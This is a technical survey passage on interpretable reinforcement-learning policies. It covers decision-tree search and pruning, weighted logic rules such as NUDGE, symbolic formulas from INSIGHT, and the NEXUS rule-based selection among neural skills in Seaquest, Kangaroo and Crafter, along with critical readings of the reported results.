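SYMPOL, which Marton, Grams and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), avoids the conversion. Its tree has hard tests on single features from the start and learns through proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm that many neural agents use. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes the straight-through operator behind this method. When the tree chooses an action, it follows one branch at each test. The algorithm treats the tests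 as smooth only when it calculates how to adjust the parameters. The adjustments are therefore approximate, but people can read the same tree that achieved the return in training.

These methods need a maximum depth or a fixed layout set in advance, so someone has to guess how large the tree should be. Kohler and colleagues also note that SYMPOL often needs extra measures to stabilise training, such as changing the batch size as it runs, before it performs as well as imitation.

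### Learning which tests to make

In 2021, Topin, Milani and colleagues proposed iterative bounding Markov decision processes, in which the agent learns when to make another test and when to act, so the tree does not need a fixed layout. Kohler and colleagues used the four-cell grid to examine why this method often fails.

At the start of each decision, the agent knows only that its coordinates $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 2. It can make an ordinary move or take an information-gathering action, such as testing whether $x$ is at most 1. The result narrows the bounds, and the agent receives a reward $\zeta$ for making the test. After an ordinary move, the bounds return to 0 and 2.

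Suppose the agent starts in the top-left cell. It tests whether $x$ is at most 1, learns that it is, and moves right. The bounds reset, so it repeats the test, learns that $x$ is now above 1, and moves down to the goal. If the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same bounds, its policy is a decision tree, with the information-gathering actions as tests and the moves as leaves. The reward $\zeta$ controls the balance between tests and moves, and the one-test tree is the best policy of this kind for any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1.

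For this to work, the policy must not receive the true coordinates, because an agent that had them would not need tests. This makes the problem difficult because it is now partially observable. Different states look identical, and the agent may not use memory to tell them apart. At the start of a decision, for example, all four cells look the same.

Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and picks the highest, works best when one policy is best from every state, and here no such policy exists. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\zeta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for each move in the goal cell, a policy that always goes down has a value of 99 from the top-right cell. The one-test tree has a value of only about 74 there because it spends every other step on a test. From the left column, the policy that always goes down never reaches the goal and has a value of 0. The value of going down without a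 test therefore depends on how often the agent is in each cell, which changes with the policy. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every problem.

Kohler and colleagues first ran several standard algorithms 100 times for each of 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. They also tried versions that could use the true coordinates only during training. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which always makes the same move. The versions with access to the coordinates found the one-test tree more often, but still not reliably.

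The team then fixed $\zeta$ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of training settings, with a million steps per run. Q-learning found the one-test tree in 3% of runs. On the ordinary four-cell problem, where it was given the coordinates and had no tests to make, it found an optimal policy in 50%. Both figures include runs with poor settings, which is why Q-learning failed half the time even on the ordinary problem, and a well-tuned learner might do better than 3% on the tree.

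Two further experiments suggest that the hidden coordinates cause the failures. In the first, the policy received the coordinates as well as the bounds, with the same tests available. The success rate was again 50%, so the extra actions alone don't explain the failures. The second used a problem in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state, as when a program sorts examples into classes. Hiding the coordinates does no harm in this case, because the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process, and the algorithms consistently found the best one-test tree.

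Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome the partial observability seems a bad direction for research, and recommend imitation or trees with a fixed structure instead. A four-cell grid is narrow evidence for such broad advice, but failure on such an easy problem is a bad sign for harder ones. They also found that imitation outperformed this kind of direct learning on cart-pole, although Topin and colleagues had originally reported similar results for both. Fixed-structure methods such as SYMPOL avoid the problem because training adjusts the whole tree at once, using the full state.

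### Searching for the best tree

If researchers know every transition probability and reward, they can search for the best tree of a given size and sometimes prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer do this with a method called OMDT, which turns the task into one large optimisation problem. Its main variables $x_{s,a}$ measure how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less:

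$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} - \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a} = p_0(s)$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters it or starts there. Without anything else, the solution would be the best unrestricted policy. Further constraints describe a tree of limited depth and set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree chooses $a$ in $s$. Because return is the thing being maximised, the solver has no reason to spend leaves on states that the tree never reaches.

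After two hours per problem, OMDT beat VIPER on eight of 13 problems, tied on three and lost on two. The clearest loss was on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a problem with 2,424 states, where VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT scored 0.43. A tree at least as good as VIPER's must exist for this problem, but OMDT's solver did not find one within the two hours.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster search called dtPaynt. It begins with the set of all trees of a given depth and calculates the best return possible if each state could use any action that some tree in the set would give it. No single tree in the set can have a higher return, so if this return doesn't beat that of the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether one tree in the set can produce the policy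 that achieves this return. If so, dtPaynt keeps that tree. If not, it splits the set in two and repeats the search on each half.

One example is a slippery maze in which the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average. Any tree for that policy needs a depth of at least four. The best tree of depth two is far simpler and takes 13.3 steps, only half a step more. In other problems, a standard program computed an optimal policy that no tree of depth five could represent, while dtPaynt found an equally good policy with a tree of depth two.

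With 20 minutes per run, dtPaynt and OMDT did about equally well on small problems. On larger problems, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT was never better than dtPaynt and usually much worse. For one communication protocol, dtPaynt found a tree with ten tests that achieved 93% of the best performance. A tree that copied the best policy exactly needed about 38 times as many tests.

The method can also shrink trees that are too large to find from scratch. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues started from a 236-test tree that copied the best policy and used dtPaynt to replace its branches one at a time. After 30 minutes, the tree had 22 tests and performed about 1% worse. The same procedure shrank another tree by less than half, from 841 tests to 452.

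*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the search into rounds. Each round calculates how valuable every state is under the current tree, then finds the tree that would most improve on it if those values stayed fixed. The second step uses branch and bound, which repeatedly divides the possible trees into groups and drops any group that can't beat the best tree found so far. Dividing by the tree's tests and leaves, rather than by what happens in each state, keeps the number of groups manageable. Each round provably finds the best tree for its fixed values, but the rounds are only guaranteed to lead to the best policy if some tree of the permitted size can represent it.

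Xiong and colleagues tested trees of depth three on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it beat OMDT on five problems, tied on one and lost on three, although Xiong and colleagues write that it won consistently. The most impressive win was on a model with 4,093 states, where the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64. The reported gain of 101% on the largest problem was a change from −0.012 to 0.0001, which is no real improvement.

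People can easily read too much into a small tree. In one problem, a tiger chases an antelope around a 5-by-5 grid, and SPOT's tree covers all 625 states with eight rules. In the rule Xiong and colleagues give for moving up, the only condition is that the tiger's vertical position is at most 0.4, but they interpret this as the tiger moving up when it is below its prey. The tree never compares the two animals' vertical positions, so the tiger may also move up when the antelope is below it.

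### Cutting down a finished tree

Exact search is impossible for most games and robots because researchers don't have a full list of states and transition probabilities. But they can still remove parts of a finished tree, run it again and see whether the score drops.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) began by distilling neural policies, the "teachers", into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Some trees matched their teachers, including one for a swimming robot, where both scored 355. Others scored much lower than their teachers, with 5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on the walking robot Walker2d. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree had scored lower than this one but come much closer to its teacher, because that teacher was weaker. How closely a tree matches its teacher is therefore a poor measure of its performance unless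 we also know how good the teacher is.

Their best pruning method counts how often the policy passes through each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts in batches, and tests the pruned tree in the game after each batch. If the score has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately, because a rarely used branch may still be essential. The minimum acceptable score depends partly on the score after the previous step. Suppose the original tree scores 200, each step may lose at most 10, and the score may never fall below 160. If one step leaves the score at 185, the next tree must score at least 175. The method also merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, which would remove useless tests like the four in the printed Pong tree.

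On a spacecraft-landing task, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored an average of 236.5, about 90% of its teacher's score. The tree with 116 leaves scored only 137.9, but the one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. These averages are unreliable because individual results had a standard deviation of about 90 to 165. Even so, the 32-leaf tree kept most of the performance with 3% of the original leaves. In cart-pole, the method reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without any loss in performance.

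A pruned tree that keeps its average score could still fail in rare situations, as the 31-node tree did in simplified Pong. Removing the least-used branches makes this more likely, because those branches handle rare situations.

### How much is search and how much is expressiveness

On small problems, we can separate the performance a tree loses to poor search from what it loses to the depth limit. For seven of their 13 problems, Vos and Verwer proved that they had found the best tree of depth three. If VIPER's tree performs worse than that one, the shortfall comes from poor search. Any remaining gap to the best unrestricted policy comes from the depth limit, so a better search could not close it.

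| Problem | States | VIPER's tree | Best tree | Lost through search | Lost through the depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock ordering | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
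| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0 |

Search was the main reason VIPER fell short in each case here, but the XOR result has a different cause from the frozen lake results. In XOR, the right action depends on two features together, and neither helps alone. VIPER fits its trees by choosing one test at a time, so it has no good way to choose the first test.

These problems were also the easiest to search, so they probably understate how much expressiveness matters. On a larger maze, the best tree that Andriushchenko and colleagues found up to depth eight scored only 0.76, and they count this maze among the problems where a good tree has to be deeper.

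A tree's tests also limit what it can express. All the trees in this section test one feature at a time, so the lower bound on leaves from the previous section applies to them however good the search is. This restriction probably explains much of the size difference between VIPER's 769-node Pong tree and the 16-node trees from the previous section, which could also test differences between features, although the two studies used different teachers and inputs. OMDT can combine better tests with better search because it can search over any kind of test it is given. Leaves can also be more expressive, for example by choosing a skill instead of a primitive action.

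For most games and robots, nobody knows the best tree of a given size. When a 1,024-leaf tree earns less than half its teacher's score on Walker2d, we can't tell from the score alone whether a better tree of the same size exists or whether the task needs more leaves or different tests.

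## Logic rules and formulas as policies

A decision tree can compare the submarine's position with that of one particular shark, but it cannot refer to "any shark". Rules in first-order logic can, because they contain variables that stand for objects.

### One rule for every enemy

Emunds and colleagues reprint a set of Seaquest rules that includes this one, slightly reworded here:

$$\text{fire left} \;\leftarrow\; \text{facing left}(P),\; \text{visible}(E),\; \text{same depth}(P,E),\; \text{right of}(P,E)$$

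The action on the left of the arrow is the rule's conclusion, and everything on the right is a condition. $P$ is the player's submarine, and $E$ is a variable that can stand for any enemy. "Visible" and "same depth" are predicates, meaning properties or relations that hold for some objects but not others. In plain English, the submarine should fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth.

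Seaquest's object list has slots for 24 sharks and submarines, and the rule covers them all. A tree has to test each slot separately. Even if one test could establish that a given enemy is in the line of fire, the tree would need 24 of them. If it has to test visibility, depth and side separately, an enemy can fail in three ways, and each failure leads to its own branch, where the tests for the remaining enemies start again. The number of tests for $n$ enemies is then

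$$T(n) = 3 + 3\,T(n-1), \qquad T(0) = 0$$

which is 3 for one enemy, 12 for two, 39 for three and about 420 billion for 24. The rule saves people all of that reading, but the computer still has to try every enemy in place of $E$.

### Learning rules with weights

Like trees, these rules are hard to train through small adjustments. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by letting facts be partly true and giving each candidate rule a weight between 0 and 1. Their method generates every rule that fits a template, then adjusts the weights through reinforcement learning.

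They tested it on stacking and unstacking blocks and on crossing a small grid beside a cliff. In the unstacking task, rule-based agents trained with four blocks earned 0.937 out of a possible 0.940. With seven blocks and no further training, they earned 0.868 out of 0.880. A neural network earned the maximum with four blocks but scored −0.980 with seven, about what an agent gets for never finishing. That failure is unsurprising because the network had never received input about the extra blocks, but it did almost as badly when the researchers only swapped the top two of the original four. On a windy version of the cliff task, however, the network scored higher than the rules from all three new starting positions.

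Generating every possible rule becomes unmanageable as the number of objects and relations grows. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduces NUDGE, a method that avoids this by using a trained neural policy to identify which rules are worth considering. One of its test games is GetOut, where the agent must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding a moving enemy.

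NUDGE converts a list of objects into facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. For example, a small function turns the distance between the agent and the enemy into a value for "close by", which might be 0.3 when the enemy is some way off.

The search for rules begins with a very general one, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". NUDGE adds one condition at a time and scores each new rule $R$ by how well it agrees with the neural policy over a set of recorded states:

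$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)} \sum_{s} \pi_{\text{net}}(s)^{\top}\, \pi_R(s)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{net}}(s)$ lists the network's action probabilities in state $s$, and $\pi_R(s)$ lists those of a policy with $R$ as its only rule. The product is large when both give the same action a high probability. $N(R)$ measures how often the rule's conditions hold, and including it keeps very general rules from scoring highly just because they nearly always apply. NUDGE keeps the best few rules, adds another condition to each, and repeats.

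With this guidance, NUDGE in its smallest setting used six rules for 3Fishes, a game about eating small fish and dodging big ones, and eight for Loot, a game about keys and chests. Versions that accepted rules without guidance from a network had 30 and 40 rules for these games and still earned less reward.

Next, NUDGE learns the weights. The designer fixes the number of slots in the policy, and each slot divides a total weight of 1 among all the candidate rules. Reinforcement learning then shifts these weights to increase the return. To choose an action, NUDGE gives each rule a score that is roughly

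$$\text{score}_r = w_r \, \max_{\tau} \prod_{l} v_l(\tau)$$

where $w_r$ is the rule's weight, $\tau$ is a way of replacing its variables with actual objects, and $v_l(\tau)$ is the truth value of condition $l$ after that replacement. (NUDGE uses a smooth approximation of the maximum so that training can work with gradients.) If several rules lead to the same action, NUDGE combines their scores in a similar way, then converts the results into action probabilities.

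The variables helped when Delfosse and colleagues moved the trained GetOut agents to a larger level with five enemies. NUDGE's average return was 3.6, compared with −20.9 for a neural policy and −22.5 for random play. The rule for jumping already applied to any enemy, so nobody had to change it.

This matching takes time. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NUDGE took 60 milliseconds per decision in Pong, compared with 2 milliseconds for a neural policy. An Atari agent that acts every four frames has about 67 milliseconds to make each decision.

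### Priorities hidden in the weights

Several rules can apply at once, and their wording doesn't show which one prevails. The GetOut rules that Delfosse and colleagues print include "jump if an enemy is close", with a weight of 0.574, and "go right if you have the key and the door is to the right", with a weight of 0.562. Suppose the agent has the key, the door is to its right and an enemy is approaching. If we ignore the other slots, the second rule scores 0.562 and the first scores 0.574 times the value of "close by", so jumping scores higher only when that value exceeds about 0.98.

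Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by keeping the rules and setting every weight to 1. In Loot, the average return fell from 5.66 to 0.51, no better than the 0.57 from random play. Someone who read every rule but not the weights would know very little about how well the policy plays.

The printed weights are also incomplete. Each slot's weights add up to 1, so for a GetOut rule with a weight of 0.291, other candidates hold the remaining 71% of the slot. In Jiang and Luo's block-stacking policy, the weights were all above 0.9. They attribute this to how their method converts scores into action probabilities, which rewards the agent for pushing useful weights all the way to 1. With ordinary normalisation, an action only has to score higher than the other actions, and they found that this made policies hard to read. NUDGE's conversion also depends only on relative scores,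 which may be why its weights stay lower.

Labels can mislead readers too. Delfosse and colleagues label rules by hand according to their apparent purpose. In 3Fishes, one rule is labeled "down to dodge" and another "up to eat", but both have the same condition, that a fish bigger than the agent is to its left. The agent can't eat a bigger fish, so the second label must be wrong, or at least doesn't follow from the rule.

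### Sixteen rules for Seaquest

The Seaquest policy that Emunds and colleagues reprint has 16 rules with 46 conditions in total.

| Purpose | Directions | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface when oxygen is low or all divers are aboard | up | 2 | 2 |
| Fire at an enemy | left, right | 2 | 8 |
| Turn or move to aim at an enemy | left, right, up, down | 4 | 12 |
| Evade an enemy | up, down | 2 | 6 |
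| Evade a missile | up, down | 2 | 6 |
| Approach a diver | left, right, up, down | 4 | 12 |

A variable covers every enemy, so 24 enemies need no more rules than one. But the policy still needs separate rules for each combination of situation, type of object and direction. Approaching a diver is a single idea to a person, but it takes four rules here that differ only in direction. The policy also uses only a small part of the joystick, and adding the missing diagonal moves would multiply the rules again. The table's rows are close to being skills, and Emunds and colleagues need at most four rules to choose among fighting, rescuing and surfacing.

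They calculate that a decision takes 23.56 condition checks on average, assuming that someone reads the rules from top to bottom, checks every condition of each rule until a rule applies, and is equally likely to stop at any of the 16 rules. NUDGE itself evaluates all the rules together, so their order does not affect what the agent does.

Emunds and colleagues print the rules without weights, so a reader cannot predict some decisions from them. The rules for evading an enemy by going up and by going down have the same three conditions: the enemy is visible, close and at the same depth. The two rules for evading missiles have the same problem. A reader can predict that the submarine will try to evade, but not in which direction. The rules also don't show whether it will surface or fire when its oxygen is low and an enemy is in front of it.

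Despite their length, the rules played Seaquest poorly. In tests by Emunds and colleagues, NUDGE scored 47 points, compared with 1,361 for a standard neural agent that also received object lists. In Kangaroo, NUDGE outscored the neural agent by 1,522 points to 950 and usually reached the top of the level, while the neural agent got about halfway on average. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of NUDGE's success on simplified versions of these games to the detailed logic that people had written into it.

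### Formulas instead of rules

A policy can also consist of formulas that turn object coordinates into a score for each action. Luo and colleagues' method, INSIGHT, learns such formulas from screen images. Image-segmentation software first labels the objects in about 10,000 frames, and a small network learns from these labels to find the objects without the software. The coordinates then go into an equation learner, a network whose units compute squares, cubes, products and sums. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, and multiplying out the rest gives a polynomial for each action.

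The formulas are too limited to explore the game well, so a separate neural policy plays during training, and the equation learner imitates it. On nine Atari games, INSIGHT performed about as well as, or better than, a purely neural agent. In Seaquest, it averaged 2,666 points, compared with 1,805 for the neural agent.

Its Pong policy has six formulas, one for each joystick input. This is one of the two for moving up:

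$$z_{\text{up}} = 0.23p_1^2 + 0.59p_1p_2 + 0.4p_2^2 + 0.11p_2 - 1.5p_4^2 - 3.6p_4 + 0.068q_3 + 1.1$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the vertical positions of the agent's and the opponent's paddles in frame $i$. Frame 4 is the current one, and positions run from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom.

Suppose the paddle has stayed at position $p$ for all four frames. The formula then simplifies to

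$$z_{\text{up}} = -0.28p^2 - 3.49p + 0.068q_3 + 1.1$$

so the score for "up" falls as the paddle gets lower. Most people would expect the opposite, since a low paddle has more room to move up. But this doesn't tell us what the agent will do, because the other five scores change as well. One of the formulas for moving down has 23 terms.

The ball doesn't appear in the formula for "up". In the 23-term formula for "down", no coefficient on the ball's position is larger than 0.15, while one on the opponent's position is −2.8. Luo and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the opponent's predictable play. Researchers found the same shortcut in the SCoBots tree and the small modular network, and here a reader can spot it just by seeing which variables have large coefficients.

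Luo and colleagues recognised that most people would find the formulas hard to read, so they asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to explain them. Its first answers were empty, such as that the policy was "complex, involving non-linear combinations of input variables". After they had it work through the formulas in stages and gave it rules to follow, its explanations correctly identified the important variables, but one got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong. The team did not measure how accurate the explanations were overall.

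### Equations over unnamed features

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) apply simpler equations to inputs that have no names. They train a neural policy on an Atari game and run it for 1,000 episodes. An image network compresses each set of frames into 16 numbers, and they fit a decision tree, a linear equation and a logistic regression to predict the policy's action from those numbers. They also calculate Shapley values, which estimate how much each number contributes to an action by averaging its effect over all combinations of the others. These values help describe the policy but are not used to fit the models.

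For one state in Ms. Pac-Man, the linear equation gives

$$5.68 - 0.419 \times 8.85 + 0.190 \times 4.40 + 0.0651 \times 8.25 + 0.272 \times 12.54 \approx 6.76$$

which rounds to 7, so the agent takes action number 7. The other 12 features are zero in this state. Anyone with a calculator can check the result, but nobody can say what the 8.85 measures. In Lipton's terms, the equation is simulatable without being decomposable. The numbering of the actions is also arbitrary, so it makes little sense for the equation to treat action 7 as lying between actions 6 and 8.

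Logistic regression avoids the numbering problem by using a separate equation for each action. In another state, the equations for actions 0, 6, 7 and 8 give 3.84, 4.89, −12.02 and 3.29. These convert to probabilities of 23%, 65%, 0% and 13%, so the policy takes action 6. With 16 features and a constant in each equation, four actions require up to 68 coefficients.

The table shows how much of the neural policy's return each model kept.

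| Game and training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74% | 64% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, deep Q-network | about 100% | 87% | 42% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 103% | 107% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | 99% | 91% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| LunarLander, deep Q-network | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |

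The linear equation did worst in every row, and it failed completely in RoadRunner, where it had to represent 18 actions on one scale. In the last row, the tree chose the same action as the neural policy in 78% of states and logistic regression did so in only 73%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward.

The trees do well in the Atari games, but the policy as a whole is still not readable because an image network turns the screen into 16 numerical features. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features lack clear meanings and leave it to future work to supply them. LunarLander's inputs, by contrast, are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so a reader can at least tell what each coefficient refers to.

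### Who supplies the predicates

NUDGE's rules are readable because people chose the predicates and wrote the functions that compute them. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if this vocabulary of predicates is rich enough. In their Atari experiments, on Asterix and Freeway, experts also supplied the candidate rules, and training only set the weights. When Luo and colleagues tested NUDGE on games without ready-made rules, they adapted the Asterix rules. NUDGE scored 0 in Seaquest and −7.2 in Pong, and the borrowed vocabulary probably explains these scores more than the learning method does.

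A supplied vocabulary of predicates makes the policy easy to edit. In a variant of 3Fishes, the agent has to eat green fish and dodge red ones, whatever their size. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the predicate "is bigger" with "same colour" without retraining the agent. The edited policy earned 3.26, compared with −0.37 for a neural policy, which nobody could edit this way.

Jiang and Luo instead let the method invent its own predicates. Their block-stacking policy has four. One turned out to mean "is directly on the floor" and another "is the top block of a column at least two blocks high". For a third, they found no meaningful interpretation. With some effort, they worked out that the policy moves free blocks from the floor onto a column of two or more. They also noticed that it has no rule for when every block is on the floor, which is how the training task begins, so the agent moves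 at random until it happens to start a column. Reading the policy exposed the missing rule, but people first had to decode the invented predicates, just as they have to decode skills that are only numbered. NUDGE doesn't invent predicates, partly for this reason.

In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) addressed a different limitation, the number of candidate rules. They put weights on individual predicates instead of on whole rules. For example, a rule with three places to fill and 20 predicates to choose from has 8,000 possible combinations, but only 60 weights to learn if each place has its own set. They report that this scales much better than earlier methods. It makes the search easier, but someone still has to work out what the resulting rules mean.

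Rules and formulas also rely on accurate object detection. NUDGE multiplies the values of a rule's conditions, so uncertain detections weaken long rules most. If every condition has a value of 0.9, the one-condition Seaquest rule for surfacing on low oxygen keeps 0.9 of its weight, while the four-condition rule for firing keeps 0.66. A less reliable detector can therefore change which rule prevails, even if the rules and their weights stay the same.

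A formula that mentions "the ball's position" is only as meaningful as the detector that supplies the number, and INSIGHT's detector is sometimes inaccurate. For the objects that its formulas use, the average error in position was about 2% of the screen in Seaquest but 15% in Freeway. The Freeway agent still scored 32.7, better than the purely neural agent, even though its numbers are a poor guide to where the cars are. INSIGHT keeps adjusting its detector while the policy learns, which roughly halved the error in Seaquest but roughly doubled it in Breakout, compared with a version whose detector stayed fixed.

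### Programs

Policies can also be short computer programs. PIRL, an early method from 2018, searches for a program that fits a sketch, which is a grammar that people write in advance to limit what the program may contain. Like NUDGE, it uses a neural policy to guide the search. Delfosse and colleagues point out that NUDGE needs no sketch, although it needs its predicates and some restrictions on how they can combine.

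Unlike weighted rules, a program makes its priorities visible through the order of its checks. If it checks for low oxygen before enemies, anyone can see that surfacing comes first. Language models have made such programs much easier to write. In 2025, Emunds and colleagues had a language model draft a short Seaquest program from the game's manual. The program chooses skills rather than joystick moves. They kept most of its structure but had to set thresholds and reorder some rules themselves.

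## Readable rules that choose among neural skills

The Seaquest program that a language model drafted for Emunds and colleagues is short because it leaves all aiming and steering to neural networks. Other researchers have used a decision tree or a planner to choose among neural skills. These designs let people read why the agent switched to a skill, but not how the skill works.

### A separate reward for each skill

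Emunds and colleagues call their design NEXUS, short for Neural Execution Under Symbols. At every step, the high-level policy selects a skill based on the object list, and that skill's network selects the joystick setting. Each skill has its own network and reward. The game's score trains only the high-level policy, and only in versions where that policy is trainable.

All the skills learn from the same play, including skills that aren't in control. Suppose the submarine picks up a diver while "fight" is active. "Fight" earns nothing for this, but the reward for "rescue" counts it, so the "rescue" network learns that those moves were good. The training target for skill $n$ is

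$$R^{\lambda}_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma\Big[\lambda R^{\lambda}_{n,t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a} Q_n(s_{t+1}, a)\Big]$$

where $r_{n,t}$ is that skill's reward at step $t$ and $Q_n$ is its network's estimate of future reward. The first term in the brackets comes from what happened next in the game, whichever skill was in control. The second estimates what skill $n$ would earn if it took over. Emunds and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 or 0.65, so both terms count.

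The skills in NEXUS stay distinct because people and a language model gave each one its own purpose from the start. NEXUS does not discover skills, so it avoids the overlap and collapse of learned options.

GPT-4o (2024), the language model that drafted the rules, also proposed the skills and wrote the code for their rewards. The ideas were mostly reasonable, but the code needed checking. The Seaquest draft calculated the number of divers aboard as six minus the number visible on screen, so it would have treated the submarine as full whenever no divers were visible. It also rewarded "fight" whenever the number of enemies fell, which also happens when a shark swims away. The Kangaroo draft rewarded every upward movement without penalising downward movement, so an agent could have earned reward by jumping on the spot.

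Emunds and colleagues corrected all three mistakes and merged or dropped some skills. For Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft, they kept the five skills that GPT-4o proposed but wrote the rewards themselves. Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but someone would still have to check for them.

### One decision in Seaquest

The final rules for Seaquest are:

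1. If oxygen is below 10 or all six divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is within 40 pixels, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Suppose oxygen is at 35, three divers are aboard, a shark is 30 pixels away and another diver is in view. Oxygen isn't low, the submarine isn't full, and the shark is close, so after three checks the agent chooses "fight". The "fight" network uses the whole object list to compute a value for each of the 18 joystick settings. If "left while firing" has the highest value, the submarine moves left and fires.

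Once the shark is gone, the second rule no longer applies and the agent switches to "rescue". When oxygen falls to 9, it surfaces, even if a diver is within reach. A person who wants different behavior can change the threshold or swap two rules without retraining, although the skills may then face situations that were rare in training.

A log of active skills doesn't always show why each was chosen. The agent may choose "fight" because an enemy is close, or only because there is nothing else to do, so the log should also record which rule applied. The agent chooses again at every step rather than waiting for a skill to finish, so it could switch back and forth many times a second if a shark hovers around the 40-pixel limit.

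### When the rules leave the choice open

NEXUS comes in three versions. The one just described uses only rules. In another, a neural network chooses the skill, so a reader can see which skill is active but not why. The third is a mixture in which rules decide which skills are allowed and a network chooses among those:

$$n_t = \arg\max_{n \,:\, c_{t,n} = 1} Q_{\text{high}}(s_t, n)$$

Here $c_{t,n}$ is 1 if the rules allow skill $n$ at step $t$, and $Q_{\text{high}}$ estimates the future game score for each choice. In Seaquest, the rules always allow "fight". They allow "rescue" when a diver is available, and "surface" when oxygen is low or the submarine is full.

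In the earlier example with the shark and the diver, this version may fight or rescue. The rules explain why it doesn't surface, but the choice between fighting and rescuing depends on the network. Emunds and colleagues show a similar scene in which the agent fights, and write that this is "likely" because the diver is near the enemy. They have to guess the reason, as anyone would with an ordinary neural policy.

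This happens most of the time. In Seaquest, the mixed agent spent about 20% of its steps on "rescue", and it chose "rescue" in 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. So the rules must have allowed "rescue" in about two-thirds of all steps. Since "fight" is always allowed, the rules alone can have determined the choice in at most about a third of all steps. The agent used "surface" in 70% of the steps where it was allowed. In the other 30%, it did something else even though its oxygen was low or its submarine was full.

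The network's choices improve play. When the team replaced them with random choices among the allowed skills, performance dropped in both Atari games, with a larger drop in Seaquest.

### Scores, divers and easier games

Emunds and colleagues trained each agent with six random seeds on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter. For comparison, they used PPO and PQN, a type of deep Q-network that learns from many games in parallel. All agents received object lists instead of pixels.

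Besides the score, the team measured progress towards the goal given in each game's manual, using the number of divers picked up in Seaquest and how far the agent climbed towards the captive joey in Kangaroo. They then tested the trained agents on versions of the games without enemies or other threats. Ordinary agents had failed on these versions in earlier studies.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Divers, no enemies | Kangaroo score | Level completed | Level completed, no threats |
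|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural choice | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |

All three versions of NEXUS made more progress than the ordinary agents on the normal games. The rules made the biggest difference in Seaquest without enemies, where the version with rules scored 9,417 and the version that chose skills with a neural network scored zero, as did PPO and PQN. The neural version did pick up some divers, so it probably never surfaced with a full load.

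Both versions had the same skill rewards, so the way they chose among skills probably accounts for most of this gap, though their skills were trained on different gameplay. Without enemies, the second rule never applies, and the agent rescues divers whenever it can. The mixed version can still choose the fighting skill when there are no enemies, which may be why it picked up far fewer divers than the version with rules alone.

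The results were less encouraging in Kangaroo, where removing the threats reduced the rule-based agent's progress from 84% to 52%. Readable rules therefore don't guarantee that an agent will cope with an easier game. The NUDGE agent, which uses flat logic rules, reached the top of the level with or without threats. In Crafter, NEXUS learned all five skills, while PQN concentrated on some of them. No version got worse when the team removed the need to drink.

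To test whether the skill rewards would be enough without separate skills, Emunds and colleagues trained single PQN networks on those rewards. In one variant, the rules determined which reward applied at each step. These agents learned to surface or to rescue divers but couldn't combine the skills, and they did much worse than NEXUS overall.

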